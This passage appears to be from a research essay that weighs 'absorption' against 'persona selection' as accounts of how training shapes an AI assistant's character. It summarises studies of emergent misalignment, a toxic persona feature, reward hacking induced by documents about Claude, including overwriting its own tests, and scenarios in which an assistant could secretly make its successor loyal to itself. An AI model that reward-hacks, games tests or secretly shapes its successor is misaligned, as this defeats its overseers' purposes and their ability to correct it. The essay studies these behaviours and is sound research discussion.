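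*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a less sinister example. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the late nineteenth century. In both cases, training a model in one habit also gave it others that tend to occur in the same kind of person.

OpenAI's Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such changes inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, each active only occasionally. Several features became more active in the versions that had turned malicious. The one with the largest effect on the bad behaviour was a feature the researchers call the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it increased the behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations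 from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found comparable directions, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make up facts. According to Marks and colleagues, instructions, examples within a conversation and training data can all move a model along the same directions. A trait that an assistant shows briefly in a role can therefore involve the same directions as one it acquires from training, though only the trained trait persists after the conversation ends.

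Even so, emergent misalignment doesn't fit absorption well. The developers trained the model to behave as a careless programmer, rather than asking it to imagine one and then describe itself. A closer human comparison is a man who takes a job selling worthless insurance and grows more callous at home.

In absorption, the self changes while the model's picture of other people stays the same, so it also matters whether the training changed only the default character. Suppose an assistant gives hostile answers 20% more often after such training. If the same model also gives hostile answers 20% more often when playing a nurse, the training has made all its characters nastier, and its picture of other people has changed along with its self-description.

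### Training on descriptions of a character

The closest case to absorption is a model learning about a character without being trained to act as that character. As Marks and colleagues recount, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the sentence that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though the training contained no examples of German replies. The important question for absorption is whether the model's own default character also became more inclined to speak German.

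In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which they present as preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether models pick up reward hacking from documents that discuss it. Reward hacking means obtaining a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as praising a phone extravagantly when the score depends on how persuasive the review is. The researchers generated one set of documents in which Claude is prone to reward hacking and another in which it never does it. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behaviour. They trained base models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, along with examples of honest answers to show the format.

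| | Before | After reading that Claude hacks | After reading that Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets of documents used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the subject alone cannot explain why they moved behaviour in opposite directions. The models seem to have used the claims in the documents. Even the rise in the lower right of the table fits this, because some of the documents about an honest Claude included the claim that doing what users want is the best way to earn reward. The results were less consistent in other models. One did not hack more after the first set, and another, which had difficulty staying on task at all, did not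 hack less after the second.

More realistic post-training removed most of the effect. Haiku no longer tried to cheat by overwriting the tests of its own code, which had already been rare (0.09% of attempts, compared with 0.02% without the documents). Small differences in milder behaviour sometimes remained. In another experiment, post-training suppressed the reasoning about reward, but when the researchers then rewarded cheating, the models trained on documents about a cheating Claude took it up again more strongly than the others, so some effect of the documents had survived that the first measurements did not detect.

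Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, worked on a larger scale and trained four models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, and only the text about AI varied. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI and replaced it with other text. The last two got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, in which the systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

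Each model then read scenarios addressed to an AI assistant and chose between two actions. In one scenario, the assistant designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's values. The table gives the share of bad choices. The invented documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Text about AI in training | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
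|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while stories of bad behaviour had a small effect that did not. Perhaps the web already contained so many stories of treacherous machines that a few more made little difference.

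These were base models, so the table shows how they predicted an AI assistant would behave. A base model that learns that lawyers dislike karaoke will also answer differently when playing a lawyer, but that wouldn't count as a change in its self-concept. The prediction becomes relevant to absorption once post-training has turned it into a default character. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the post-trained model that had been trained on text about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time on the scenarios from articles, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

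### Selecting a character or absorbing one

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, interpret all these results differently. They agree that a base model simulates many characters, and add that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, each training example serves as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. They do not claim the idea is new, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

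The account extends the author-mixture formula from text to training. Suppose a network at first treats the Assistant as one of three characters, and is then trained on an answer in which the Assistant slips in insecure code.

| | Competent helper | Careless helper | Malicious character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Chance of inserting insecure code unasked | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
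| Product | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| Probability after | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The probability of the malicious character rises from 2% to 23%, and wishes to harm people become more likely too. If the user had asked for insecure code, each of the three characters might have supplied it with probability 0.9, and the probabilities of the characters would not have changed. This matches an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, in which training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious when researchers reworded the prompts so that users explicitly asked for the insecure code.

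Selection also explains why assistants sometimes describe themselves in ways that nobody trained them to. One Claude model, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues think that the network draws on human characters when it simulates the Assistant, and occasionally describes the Assistant as having a body like theirs.

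The evidence from inside the networks supports selection less than it first appears to. Marks and colleagues point to the toxic persona feature and the Assistant Axis because both existed before post-training, but absorption would also use existing concepts. If a man becomes bolder by imagining his colleague, he knew what boldness was beforehand, and his brain presumably already represented it.

One of Tice and colleagues' results is awkward for both accounts. After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about bad AIs behaved better than the one raised on ordinary text, though it had started out slightly worse. If it had absorbed the bad AIs' traits, it should have kept some of them. If post-training only supplied the same evidence to both models, the one that began with a higher probability of a bad character should have ended with a higher one too. Tice and colleagues suggest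 that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. A defender of selection could put this in terms of evidence, because a network that knows exactly how a treacherous AI talks will find polite honesty more telling. (Other ways of adding the stories did leave a lasting increase in bad behaviour.)

The two accounts differ most clearly over text about somebody else. On the selection account, a description changes the Assistant only if it bears on who the Assistant is. Hu and colleagues used documents that did so by design, because they described Claude and the models were to become Claude. Training on them is therefore more like a person reading her own biography than like her imagining a colleague.

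A sharper experiment would train the model on documents about a rival assistant that hacks rewards, with repeated statements that Claude does not. Selection predicts that Claude will hack no more than before, and probably less. Absorption predicts that it will hack more, because the network has spent the whole training modelling an assistant that cheats. The researchers would also need to test the model in a few unrelated roles, such as a nurse and a chess player. If those characters also started cheating, the documents would have made cheating more likely in general. If cheating rose only in the default character, selection would be a hard explanation to defend, because the documents plainly described someone else.
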